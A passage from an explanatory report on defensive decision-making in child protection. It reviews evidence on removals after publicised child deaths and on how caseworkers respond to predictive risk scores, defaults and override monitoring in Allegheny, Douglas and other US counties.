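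Students may have less to lose by being frank. In *Defensive practice as 'fear-based' practice*, Whittaker and Havard (2015) held three focus groups with 90 final-year social work students in total, who discussed examples and voted electronically on whether each was defensive. Most of the students could describe defensive practice they had seen on placement, according to The Social Care Elf's review of the research, *Something old, something new*. The examples included exaggerating a risk for self-protection and avoiding families, confrontation or supervision.

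Fear can also make social workers less cautious, leaving children less protected. A social worker who puts off a visit to a hostile father avoids a confrontation but misses a chance to see the child. A count of removals would not show this.

The students disagreed about what counts as defensive practice. In one example, a manager thinks a client is at risk, and the social worker disagrees and records the disagreement. A third of the students called this severely defensive, while 29% said it was not defensive at all. The students also described defensive practice as "part of the culture", something people pick up from colleagues without much thought. If that is right, many workers may no longer notice a conflict between protecting themselves and helping the client, so asking them about their motives would not reveal it. The research supports the claim that students commonly see defensive practice,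 but it does not show how common it is among qualified staff.

Some evidence also suggests that workers who feel exposed act differently. *Advancing the field of decision-making and judgment in child welfare and protection* (Fluke, López López and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research in which practitioners who felt less supported at work were more likely to place children outside the home. This correlation may not be causal, because a badly run office might have both unsupported workers and families in deeper trouble.

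### Removals after publicised deaths

The United States offers a better test than England, because many agencies have had scandals at different times. In January 2006 seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown died of a beating in Brooklyn, after New York City's child protection agency had investigated her family and left her at home. The *New York Post* put the story on its front page nine days in a row. Within a week the agency had disciplined six workers, suspending three without pay. Removals in the city rose from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006 and stayed almost twice as high as before for five years.

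In *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, Heath (2023) tested whether this pattern was general. Heath searched 108 local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 for months with exceptionally heavy coverage of maltreatment deaths and found 60 such episodes. For each one, Heath compared removals in the affected state or county with removals in places without a recent scandal, from two years before the episode to two years after. The 55 states and counties in the sample contain about 82% of American children under ten.

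After a scandal, the rate at which agencies removed young children from home for the first time rose by 19%, and it was still higher two years later. Without a scandal, removals fell by an average of 1.8% a year, and only 3.9% of year-to-year changes within an agency's area were increases of more than 19%.

Heath's findings suggest that agencies respond mainly to scrutiny after a child dies of maltreatment. Maltreatment kills about three children a month in the average state, so an agency should learn very little about the general level of danger from one more death. If investigators were learning from deaths, they would react slightly to each one, whether or not it made the news. Instead, removals increased by 23.1% when stories ran in the first five pages of the newspaper, but by only 5.7%, which could be chance, when equally heavy coverage ran further back. After months of only slightly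 raised coverage, removals rose a little and fell back within a year. Coverage also depended on other news, and none of the 60 episodes of heavy coverage began in a month when a local team was playing in a major final or a mass shooting had occurred nearby. Removals began to climb up to three months before coverage peaked, which is harder to explain. Heath suggests that agencies knew of the death and expected the publicity, which is plausible because half of the deaths occurred at least two months before the peak.

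The earlier studies Heath summarises are weaker. Jagannathan and Camasso found that agencies do more in years with more maltreatment deaths, but some third factor could cause both. Warburton and colleagues found that removals of older children rose after one notorious death in Canada. Gainsborough linked American scandals between 2002 and 2004 to new laws but not to new spending, which fits Munro's complaint about rules. In an often-told story from Illinois, a former head of the state agency kept what he called his "EKG chart". The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, which campaigns against needless removals, says the chart showed removals spiking in any week when a child's death was on a Chicago front page (NCCPR, 2019). Advocates call such a surge a "foster-care panic".

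### Were the extra removals mistakes?

Heath found little sign of the indiscriminate removals that "panic" implies. The public reported hardly any more families after a scandal, and hotline workers screened in only about 4% more reports. The main change came later in the process, when removals per screened-in report rose by about 10%. Heath also built a model to predict which children, if left at home, would be the subject of another investigation within six months. Removals rose by 30% among the tenth of children with the highest predicted risk and did not rise among the four tenths with the lowest.

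Heath takes this as a sign that agencies respond purposefully. It is also what the threshold model predicts for a frightened worker: as her threshold drops, the first extra children she removes are those who had been just below it. They are likely to look fairly risky. Only about 5% of American investigations end in removal, so even in the top tenth at least half of the children normally stay at home, and there are plenty of borderline cases for her to reconsider. Fear would reach the lowest-risk children only if it were extreme. The courts' later decisions suggest that some of the added cases were indeed less clear-cut, because the share of removed children whose parents permanently lost their rights within two years fell by 8%. (Judges may also have changed their standards.)

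Some of the extra removals probably protected children. In the 15 states and counties with suitable hospital data, admissions with injury as the main diagnosis fell by 7.4% among children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer families. Admissions for conditions that often result from maltreatment fell by 10.1%. There was no such change among privately insured children, who seldom come to the agencies' attention. This amounts to about one fewer injury admission for every six extra removals. Whether the extra removals did more good than harm depends on how much removal harms the other children removed.

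These results strengthen the case that agencies had been leaving some children in danger before the scandal. So do the Douglas County figures, since many of the high-scoring children whom staff had screened out later entered care. A frightened worker can therefore make a decision that turns out well for the child, but the decision was still defensive if she believed it would turn out badly.

The response was less well targeted in that removals increased by 12.67 per 10,000 Black children and by 4.00 per 10,000 white children. The percentage increases were similar because Black children had started from a higher rate, but the gap also widened between children with the same predicted risk. Heath suggests that racial stereotypes may be part of the reason. New information about danger to children in general would not obviously widen that gap.

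Heath's data cannot isolate the effect of fear, because a scandal often brings money, staff and new orders along with blame. After Nixzmary Brown's death, New York's mayor announced $16 million for staff and training, and the agency reviewed its open cases and changed its policy on investigations. An investigator might then remove more children because her manager told her to, or because she now had time to investigate properly. To find out whether she was protecting herself, researchers would need to know what she thought was best for each child, and administrative records do not contain that.

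### Caution and child deaths

If fear of another death drives the extra removals, it matters whether they prevent deaths. Heath found no change in the number of young children dying from accidents or homicide after a scandal, and could rule out a change of more than about 5%. Researchers at Rutgers reached a similar result in January 2026. They compared ten years of data from all 50 states and found no association between rates of entry into foster care and rates of maltreatment deaths, according to the university's announcement, *STUDY* (2026). NCCPR says in *The “logic” behind America’s massive child welfare surveillance state* (2026) that the result demolishes the main argument for taking more children away.

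Comparing states could hide a protective effect of removal, because states with more dangerous homes may both remove more children and have more deaths. Official counts of maltreatment deaths are also unreliable. Child Welfare Monitor's *Did maltreatment fatalities in Texas really decline?*, a post on a blog critical of efforts to shrink foster care, argues that an apparent fall in Texas came from reclassifying deaths. Heath's count avoids that problem because it includes every accident and homicide, but it also includes many deaths that no social worker could have prevented. Preventing deaths is also only one purpose of removal, as the injury figures show.

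NCCPR also makes the opposite claim, that panics cause deaths by overwhelming agencies. NCCPR's *Foster Care Panics* says that deaths of New York children "known to the system" rose by 50% between 1996 and 1998, during an earlier surge in removals. But an agency that investigates more families will know more of the children who die, even if no more children are dying.

Blame has not made American agencies steadily more cautious, either. Entries to foster care in Washington State fell every year from 2017 to 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *A Fatal Collision*, and Indiana's foster care caseload has halved. In Indiana, officials credit better support for families, but Child Welfare Monitor's *A Reality Check on Family First* warns that an agency can get the same result by leaving children in homes it would once have removed them from. In November 2026, NCCPR (2026) accused New Mexico's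 agency of a foster-care panic. Child Welfare Monitor and NCCPR both infer from the number of removals that an agency's threshold is wrong, but that number alone does not show where the threshold should be.

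## What happens when the tool sets the default decision in child protection?

Allegheny County makes investigation the default for families with the highest risk scores, so hotline staff have to override the tool to close a report about one of them without investigating. After the county introduced the rule in 2016, staff investigated more of these families but still closed about a quarter of the reports. Some staff later told researchers they had followed the tool against their own judgment because they believed someone was watching how often they overrode it. This is unusually direct evidence of staff following a risk tool to protect themselves, though it comes from only a few people.

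### How the Allegheny protocols work

Pennsylvania requires an investigation of the most serious reports, those alleging abuse as state law defines it, whatever the score. The county may investigate or close the rest, which mostly concern problems such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. Reports in this second group made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

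For a report of this kind, a call screener talks to the caller, searches the county's records for the people involved and runs the tool. What she sees next depends on the score and the children's ages.

| Family | What the screener sees | Default | What an override takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Screen in | A supervisor's approval and a written reason |
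| Score of 1 to 12, with all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Screen out | No special approval |
| All others | The score | None | Nothing to override |

The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. Allegheny's screeners see the score before they make their recommendation, while Douglas County planned to reveal it only after the team had decided.

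The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave these thresholds in 2024. The tool has had the high-risk default from the start, but the low-risk default dates from November 2018. At first, the low-risk default covered only families with a score below 10 and no child under 12, and the county widened it in October 2019. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) lists no later change to it, and the county's public page on the tool mentions no new rules for 2025 or 2026.

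As in Douglas County's plan, closing a high-risk report is harder than investigating a low-risk one. The little feedback screeners receive is also lopsided. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners do not normally find out what happened to the families they made recommendations about. The rare exception is after a death or near-death, when staff may learn that they closed a report on a child who was in danger.

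### Decisions before and after the launch

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, is the most detailed study of how staff responded. They compared 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the tool's launch with 10,946 from the 17 months after it. They left out reports that the law required staff to investigate, reports about families already under investigation, and the few reports after the launch for which the tool showed no score.

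The first version of the tool scored each child's risk of another report and risk of removal, and the screener saw the higher score. Only a removal score of 18 or more was meant to trigger the "mandatory" flag, the forerunner of today's high-risk protocol. The researchers calculated the score every report should have received, including reports made before the launch, when screeners saw no scores.

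| Removal score | Screened in before launch | Screened in after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 65% | 77% |
| Below 18 | 61% | 49% |
| All reports | 63% | 57% |

Before the launch, staff treated the two groups almost alike, with a gap of 4 percentage points between them. Afterwards the gap grew to 28 points. The county can investigate only so many families, so the extra visits to high-scoring families probably took the place of visits to others. The tool changed which families got a visit more than it changed the number of visits, which is consistent with the threshold model. Fogliato and colleagues found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a long-running trend is unlikely to explain the change.

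They then used a regression to estimate the odds of an investigation (the chance that staff investigate divided by the chance that they don't), taking account of the type of allegation, the time of year and the worker who handled the call. Before the launch, each extra point on the score was associated with about 7% higher odds. Nobody could see the score then, so staff were presumably responding to some of the same facts that the model uses. If seeing the score had persuaded them to pay more attention to risk, each point should have made a bigger difference after the launch, but on average it didn't.

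Qualifying for the flag made a large difference to whether a report was investigated. One family could score 19 because it was likely to be reported again and not qualify, while another could score 19 because of a high risk of removal and qualify. After the launch, the odds of investigation for reports that qualified more than tripled relative to reports with the same score that did not. The averages hide some variation, because among families with high scores, staff seem to have responded more to the score itself once they could see it.

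### The flags that never appeared

The default on the screen cannot fully explain the rise from 65% to 77%. The 77% covers all 2,849 reports that should have carried the flag, but because of a software fault, the flag appeared on only 891 of them. Staff investigated about the same share of these reports whether or not it appeared.

The fault arose when the tool looked up a family's records during the call and the database wrongly returned zeros. This could, for instance, leave a family's past involvement with child protection out of the calculation and make the score too low. Other scores were too high. Some scores also differed from the researchers' later calculation because staff had since corrected who was involved in the case.

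The score on the screen differed from the recalculated one in about 78% of the reports, but by more than five points in only about 10%. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected "only a small fraction" of reports. They may have meant only the larger errors, since the 78% also includes small differences and later corrections.

Fogliato and colleagues used the errors to test whether staff simply followed the displayed score. Staff investigated a larger share of the families whose displayed scores were too low than of families with the same true score and no error. If they had simply followed the score, they would have investigated a smaller share. Their investigations of these families were also more likely to end with the county offering services or reopening an old case. Screeners still had the caller's story and the family's records, and they seem to have noticed dangers that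 the displayed score missed.

The errors were not random, however, so this was not a clean experiment. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, and nobody has been able to reproduce the fault. Families with understated scores seem to have been in more trouble than other families with the same correct score. Staff may therefore have been reacting to problems that even the correct score would have missed.

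The same difficulty affects the comparison of reports with and without the flag. Of the reports that should have had a flag but didn't, 86% also had a score that was too low, which suggests that these families were riskier than the ones whose flags appeared. Staff would be expected to investigate riskier families more often, but they investigated both groups at the same rate, and the flag may have raised the rate for the less risky group. When the regression separates the missing flag from the understated score, a missing flag is associated with about 20% lower odds of investigation. The display probably had some effect, but a much smaller one than the jump from 65% to 77% suggests.

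Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons why staff investigated so many families whose flags were missing. Most of these families still had fairly high scores on the screen, and the tool's arrival may have led staff to give more weight to a family's history, much as Green and Chen's volunteers gave more weight to risk when they saw a prediction. Neither explanation involves fear of blame, and closing a report without a flag would not have counted as an override.

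The opposite mistake, showing a flag when there should have been none, suggests self-protection more strongly. Staff investigated the 41 reports with a mistaken flag more often than similar reports without one, and the investigations led to services less often, as would happen if staff had made needless visits because of the flag. With only 41 reports, chance could explain the result. Fogliato and colleagues describe it as a hint of automation bias, but they note that closing these reports required a supervisor's approval. A screener might have seen that the family was safe and still not wanted to ask for that approval.

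### How often supervisors override the default

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that Chouldechova and colleagues found in 2018 that supervisors had overridden about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins. Fogliato and colleagues similarly found that staff closed 23% of the reports that should have had the flag. Allegheny's staff did not always follow the tool, and any penalty they expected for overriding it was not enough to stop them.

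Staff overrode the default on a quarter of the reports, but they would have investigated many of the others without the tool. Out of 100 reports with a removal score of 18 or more, staff would have investigated about 65 without the tool and investigated 77 with it. The default, the score and everything else that came with the tool led to a net increase of about 12 investigations per 100 reports. Some of these probably happened because staff had learned something from the score, others because staff had come to care more about long-term risk, and others because nobody wanted to justify an override. Defensive agreement with the default is therefore likely to account for only a fraction of the decisions that match it.

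The extra investigations also appear to have had some use. After the launch, the share of all investigations that led to services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened an old case rose from 11% to 16%. Among families who qualified for the flag, Fogliato and colleagues found that investigations led to one of these outcomes at least as often as before. As with the removals that follow a scandal, these results do not establish motive. The county also decides who needs services, so the outcomes are not an independent check on its decisions.

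Screeners' own ratings provide better evidence about judgment. Chouldechova and colleagues asked screeners to rate each case from 1 to 3 for risk and from 1 to 3 for the severity of the threat to the child's safety, then multiplied the two ratings. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, decisions followed these ratings more closely than they followed the tool's score. If most staff had been following the tool to avoid blame, their decisions should have matched the score more closely than their own ratings.

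### Who is counting the overrides?

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors about five years after the tool's launch. They also sat beside most of them in the hotline office to watch them take calls and make decisions, and asked them to think aloud.

Several staff felt pressure not to disagree with the tool "too often". They had attended, or heard about, monthly meetings in which an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default. They did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but in some months they felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit. Some said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment.

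One of them described a typical case. A family's history puts it under the high-risk protocol, but the allegation is minor and nobody sees a safety problem. The screener asks whether she really has to assign the case for investigation. The person describing the case talks it through with her because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". If they order a visit they think is harmful only to avoid that accusation, the decision is defensive.

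They feared criticism for failing to use the tool, not an inquiry into a child's death. German managers likewise blamed their defensive decisions on conflict at work far more often than on legal consequences. Even mild criticism can matter, because every override adds to the monthly count.

Having to write an explanation also makes overriding the score more burdensome. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the county's designers wanted the explanation to make staff stop and think, and to let them report mistakes in the score. Staff found it tedious and said they seldom got useful replies to their comments, and that the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some had given up commenting. Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. If so, the override rate of a quarter, which comes from the tool's early years, may be out of date.

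Supervisors also faced pressure from investigators, who complained to one supervisor about being sent to families who did not seem to need a visit. The supervisor had sometimes ordered such visits because of pressure from above, but found this hard to explain because investigators cannot see the score. Following the tool therefore protected supervisors from criticism by managers, but not by colleagues. The researchers also watched the same supervisor close a report with a score of 13, partly to spare the investigators.

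Not everyone described the tool as a source of pressure. All four supervisors and some screeners said it helped them when they were unsure. One screener thought it might correct for personal bias, for example when a dirty house offends a visitor's values but poses no danger. Others said they never changed their minds because of the score. These statements are hard to check, and the researchers saw at least one screener do what she said she had never done.

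The interviews are convincing evidence that defensive agreement happens in Allegheny, but they cannot show how often. The researchers interviewed thirteen people and did not count how many had gone against their own judgment or in how many cases. Staff who resented the tool may also have found it easier to blame management for a decision than to admit they had been unsure.

In its 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged that some of the interviewed screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, but it put more emphasis on their limited understanding of how the score worked. It noted that supervisors "regularly" override the defaults, and it concluded from the research as a whole that staff use the tool prudently. It did not say whether anyone counts overrides, or whether too many would get a worker into trouble.

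The county promised better training and individual feedback on overrides that might "improve or weaken performance". To give that feedback, managers would have to look at who overrode what. Staff who already feel watched might take this as proof that they are. But a manager who praised a good override would give staff reason to think that disagreeing with the tool was safe.

### Changing the answers instead of overriding the tool

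When a default is hard to override, staff may try to change the score, which is easiest with a checklist they fill in by hand. In *The goldilocks problem*, Bosk and Feely (2020) compared two US states that used the same SDM risk assessment in very different ways. They reviewed each state's policies and interviewed caseworkers and supervisors.

In one state, the legislature had made the assessment compulsory and agencies treated the result as binding. Workers said they could use nothing else to decide what happened to a family, which the checklist's developers had never intended. According to UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, some workers got round this by changing their answers to raise or lower the family's assessed risk until it led to the outcome they thought right.

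In the other state, workers also had to complete the assessment, but it had little or no influence on what they did next. Most relied on their own judgment and discussions with their supervisors. They therefore had no reason to change an answer, but they also got little benefit from a tool that should have made decisions more consistent. Feely told UConn Today that the developers wanted workers to combine the score with their judgment but never explained how, so each state had to work it out for itself.

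The comparison suggests that the form mattered less than the rule attached to it. However, the evidence comes from interviews in only two states, which no doubt differed in other ways, and nobody knows how many workers altered their answers. The behaviour makes sense, because an override leaves a record that a manager can question, whereas an altered answer makes the worker and the tool appear to agree. An agency that judged its staff by their override rate could therefore get more false answers while the rate improved.

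A worker who changes an answer to spare a family a harmful intervention is doing what she thinks best for the family, so her decision is not defensive, but the false answer hides that she has departed from the tool. Other workers in the strict state followed the score and took further action with families whom they would not otherwise have considered at risk. Feely gave the example of a parent who takes antidepressants and has a child with autism. Both are fixed facts on a checklist, so the parent can't do anything to improve the result. Even the workers who followed the score may have been obeying a rule that left them no choice, rather than protecting themselves.

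Allegheny's screeners have less room to alter the result, because the tool takes most of its information from records that they cannot edit. The county also gives them few details of the model, because the model's designers feared that staff would game it. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff invented their own ways to learn about it. They bet on the score before they ran the tool. They sometimes left a relative out, ran the score, then put the relative back and ran it again to see the difference.

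Even a tool based on records depends on what the screener chooses to enter, and the choice of whom to list can decide the outcome. One screener recalled a mother with no history whose report became an automatic screen-in when staff added the father, because he had children with other women and those families had a long history. Staff who experimented with which relatives to list seem to have been trying to understand the tool, not to cheat it. But one person said they did not want to go "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, for fear of raising the score unfairly.

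### What a default adds to a score

Over a longer period, too, the biggest change in Allegheny came where the default applied. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 discretionary reports from 2010 to September 2019. For reports from 2013 onwards they used scores from a later version of the model, recalculated for every year, so the faulty scores on the screen did not affect their comparison. They found that investigations increased mainly among families scoring 18 to 20, and they give the high-risk protocol much of the credit. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool and still work with the county.)

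The default had mixed effects. Staff less often closed a report on a high-scoring family in which a child then entered foster care within six months. They more often investigated a high-scoring family in which no child entered care. By that measure, the county missed fewer children in the top band but had more false positives there. Among lower-scoring families, the number of false positives fell. However, an investigation can help a family without leading to foster care, and the share of reports that led to an investigation with no confirmed allegation fell at every level of risk.

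The default may also have made staff treat similar families more consistently. Before the tool launched, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest-scoring families. Differences between individual screeners also shrank.

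Fogliato and colleagues, who looked only at the first 17 months, found that the gap stayed at 9 points. They calculated that it would have been 15 points if the scores alone had decided whom the county investigated. Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022, which Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss as purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The comparison still matters for the question of blame, because if staff became too frightened to use their own judgment, the county would move closer to that 15-point gap.

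In all these before-and-after comparisons, the families subject to the default also have the most alarming scores, so it is hard to tell whether the default or the score changed people's decisions. One solution is to compare families just above the threshold with families just below it, whose risks should be nearly the same. Fogliato and colleagues rejected this method for the first version of the tool because its scores moved in jumps, and families on either side of the threshold might have differed in important ways.

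*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) did use the method, apparently in Allegheny. It found that children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the report than those just below it. Investigations also made parents more likely to go to jail. The method relies on a jump in investigations at the threshold, so these results suggest that a default can change decisions about families with almost identical scores. They also suggest that some of the extra investigations helped the child, whatever the staff's reasons for ordering them.

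In the same office, scores in the middle range do not set a default. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they found scores of about 10 to 14 hard to interpret, and they generally disregarded them. The comparison is imperfect because a middling score is also less informative than an extreme one. But a screener who ignores a 12 doesn't have to ask anyone or write anything down, and her decision will not appear in a monthly count of overrides. With a default, managers can record and question the same disagreement, and staff who are afraid of criticism can avoid this by accepting the default.

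Screeners can also feel that pressure in cases the rule doesn't cover. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her decide to close a report, run the tool and switch to recommending an investigation. "I have to recommend it," she said, although the score was below the threshold and she was free to close the report.

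## What happens when the score is only advice?

Several American counties show their staff a risk score but leave them free to ignore it. In studies from these counties, the score usually changed only a small share of decisions. Staff who saw the score investigated slightly more high-scoring families in one county and fewer low-scoring families in another. The studies contain only a few hints that staff followed a score to protect themselves, although none set out to measure motives.

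### Team screening in Colorado

In Colorado a team usually decides whether to investigate a report. Douglas County calls it a RED team, for "read, evaluate and direct". The team looks up the parents' criminal records and the children's earlier contact with the agency, reads the new report, discusses it and agrees on a decision. It then opens the score and makes the decision final. The whole process takes about 12 minutes per report, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

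*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied a larger, unnamed Colorado county where teams see the score earlier. After the team hears the full account of the call, one member, usually the supervisor, looks up the score, and the team then talks until everyone agrees. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score, but nobody faced professional consequences for ignoring it. Teams wrote the score in their notes for at least 73% of the children for whom it was available.

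Neither county set a default, so the override penalty should be smaller than in Allegheny, where some staff believed that managers were counting their overrides. It may not be zero, because someone who reviews a case after a child's death could find the score in the notes. In Douglas County, closed high-scoring reports were also due for closer review, according to the plan Vaithianathan and colleagues described. Workers might be less afraid when they share a decision, since no single person closed the report, but none of the studies compared teams with people deciding alone.

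### How often a score changed a team's mind

Douglas County videotaped RED team meetings for researchers soon after it introduced the tool. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the scores, so only some reports came with a score. The researchers found only two reports on which a team changed its decision after seeing the score, both times in favour of investigating.

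One was a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, and the team had decided to close it. When the score came up as 16, a worker said the child's lacerations kept them "on the fence", because nobody had been able to rule out abuse. The other report alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case, so the team had seen no need for a second one. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was no longer comfortable with that decision. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open case and proposed merging the two into one investigation.

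Neither change looks clearly defensive. Both teams had grounds to worry about the child, and the researchers do not report anyone saying that an investigation would do more harm than good. The high score may simply have led the teams to look at the evidence again.

Another team came closer to describing an override penalty. Its members had decided to close a report but worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". Eiermann and colleagues do not count this case among the changed decisions, so the team apparently closed the report anyway.

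More often, a team that disagreed with a score explained why the score was wrong. One team closed a neglect report with a score of 19 after a worker pointed out that the child had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school. Other workers attributed high scores to a parent's drinking, or to old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. Some of these objections were sound, because the model doesn't use information from the current report. But the researchers never saw anyone criticise a score that matched the team's own view. A team that questions only the scores it disagrees with will avoid following some bad scores, but it will also fail to learn from some good ones. This matters in Douglas County, where many of the high-scoring children whom staff had screened out before the tool was introduced later entered care.

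Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and teams' decisions. Each extra point was associated with about 2% lower odds of an investigation, with a margin of error from about 9% lower to 6% higher. In Allegheny, the odds rose by about 7% per point even before staff could see the scores, and the small sample in Eiermann's study only narrowly rules out a link of that size. The test also doesn't measure the effect of seeing a score, which would require comparing teams that saw it with teams that did not. The transcripts are more useful here because they record what a team had decided before it looked at the score and what it did afterwards.

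The workers knew about the cameras. "Yes, this is why they're watching us," one told another. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that the workers censored themselves much, since they chatted freely about their personal lives and did not know what the researchers were looking for. That is reasonable, but people who talk openly about their personal lives may still hesitate to say that they want to protect themselves from blame. A team might also defend its own judgment more firmly in front of researchers than it would in private. And a worker who orders a visit to protect herself can always describe it as concern for the child, so some defensive decisions would be undetectable even in a perfect transcript.

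### More caution at high scores

The transcripts came from a larger experiment. Douglas County introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman report in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025) that teams that could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues, who include Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, call this suggestive evidence of risk aversion and think the teams may have become more concerned about false negatives.

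If the teams had only been learning from the scores, low scores should have reduced investigations about as much as high scores increased them. Staff had been investigating nearly half of the lowest-scoring children, so they had plenty of room to cut back. A one-sided response would suggest that something besides learning influenced their decisions. The county's lopsided plan for reviews is one possible explanation.

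But the response may have gone in both directions. *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) describes the trial's 2021 results as including fewer investigations below the median score as well as more above it, which looks much more like ordinary learning than defensiveness.

The trial also had little statistical power, so it could easily have missed real effects. The county randomised by team and day, so a family reported twice could have no score the first time and a score the second. Grimon and Mills point out that most reports concern families who have been reported before, so the two groups became harder to tell apart over time. The pandemic disrupted the trial too. The trial could not establish whether the extra investigations left children better or worse off.

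A newer trial found a similar response to high scores at a later stage of the process. In Northampton County, supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomly gave them a score alongside the usual records in a trial covering 4,752 children's referrals over 14 months. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and made little difference for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. This suggests that at least some of the added caution was useful, although children in foster care may also be reported less often because they are no longer at home.

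Professionals can become more cautious after seeing a high score even when they have nothing to fear. Trail recruited about 250 people, most of them lawyers with experience of child welfare or juvenile cases. The group included 13 law students but only 10 judges. Participants imagined being the judge in two cases of possible neglect, one involving Jonas, aged ten, and the other Carlos, aged five. They rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to order the state to take custody of the child. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score and answered again.

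Participants' first answers were the best predictor of their second, but the scores also had an effect. On custody, after allowing for first answers, people who saw a high score were about 0.6 points closer to removal for Jonas and 0.8 points closer for Carlos than people who saw a low one. For a medium score of 10, the differences from the low score were 0.3 and 0.4. Trail concludes that putting a number on even a moderate risk makes lawyers more cautious. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the low score may have reassured people instead.

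The experiment probably exaggerates how much a score would influence a professional at work. Participants were told the tool was 90% accurate, which is better than any real tool Trail discusses. Asking people to reconsider "given the new predictive risk modeling score" also encourages them to change their answers. But nobody's job depended on the answer and no child could be harmed, so fear of blame cannot explain the changes. Like the volunteers in Green and Chen's experiments, the participants may have believed the score, or may have given risk more weight once they saw it as a number. The small increase in caution in Douglas County could have the same causes.

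Courts do not normally see the scores, and Allegheny designed its tool so that judges would not see them. Trail argues that lawyers should be able to obtain a score that led to a case, because it is evidence like any other. If lawyers could do this, a team that dismissed a high score would have more reason to worry about defending the decision later.

### Fewer investigations at low scores

A large county in the western United States had the opposite pattern. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied its screening teams, which work much like Douglas County's. The county introduced a score in December 2021, but because of a technical problem, the case management system could display it only in morning sessions, so afternoon teams decided without it.

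The researchers collected about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each child in each report. They concluded that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to send more of them for a less intrusive, informal assessment. Teams did not investigate more high-risk families. In the model with the most adjustments, the investigation rate was about 9 percentage points lower for families in the "low" and "medium" bands and about 2 points lower at the two extremes.

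This evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests, partly because the estimates come from only 6,845 of them. The timestamps were also too unreliable for Haim and Vaithianathan to tell morning sessions from afternoon ones before the launch, so they could not compare how decisions in each changed, as the difference-in-differences design they describe would require. Morning and afternoon teams also handled somewhat different reports, since overnight calls were more likely to go to a morning team. In a larger set of 12,243 records from after the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. One sentence in the results describes an increase in investigations at low scores, although the abstract, the discussion and the regression estimates point to a decrease.

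Teams could have taken a low score as evidence that a family was safe, or used it to protect themselves from blame for closing a report they already wanted to close. Either effect should be greatest for families in the "very low" band. Teams without the score investigated about half of those families, which left plenty of room for a reduction, but the score made almost no difference there. Neither explanation fits this result well, and differences between morning and afternoon reports may account for some of it.

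The effects also faded after the first few months, even though teams consulted the score increasingly often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate. Fear of being caught ignoring the score would not obviously fade, unless staff noticed that teams suffered no consequences for ignoring it. Haim and Vaithianathan think a county in this position could require teams to investigate every high-scoring report unless they give reasons not to. This would be close to Allegheny's default, which changed decisions more but also made some staff feel watched.

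The same county offers a small test of whether presentation affects decisions. Its screen showed each score with a risk label and a colour, from green to red, but the county never told staff what to do at each colour. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and just below each boundary. Where the label changed from "high" to "very high" and the colour from orange to red, teams investigated more families and opened more formal investigations. Families on either side of the boundary had almost the same predicted risk, so the change in label and colour gave teams very little new information. Perhaps staff did not want to close a red report, or perhaps they just noticed red more. But teams also investigated fewer families just above the boundary between "very low" and "low", which neither idea explains, and the other two boundaries had no effect. Because the results are so mixed, the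 increase at red could easily be due to chance.

### Did children fare better?

The trial by Grimon and Mills is the best evidence on whether advice helps children when staff are free to ignore it. For 17 months from November 2020, the larger Colorado county randomly decided which households' scores its teams could see. A household normally stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, which avoided the main problem with the Douglas County design. The trial covered 4,681 children, whom Grimon and Mills followed through statewide hospital records.

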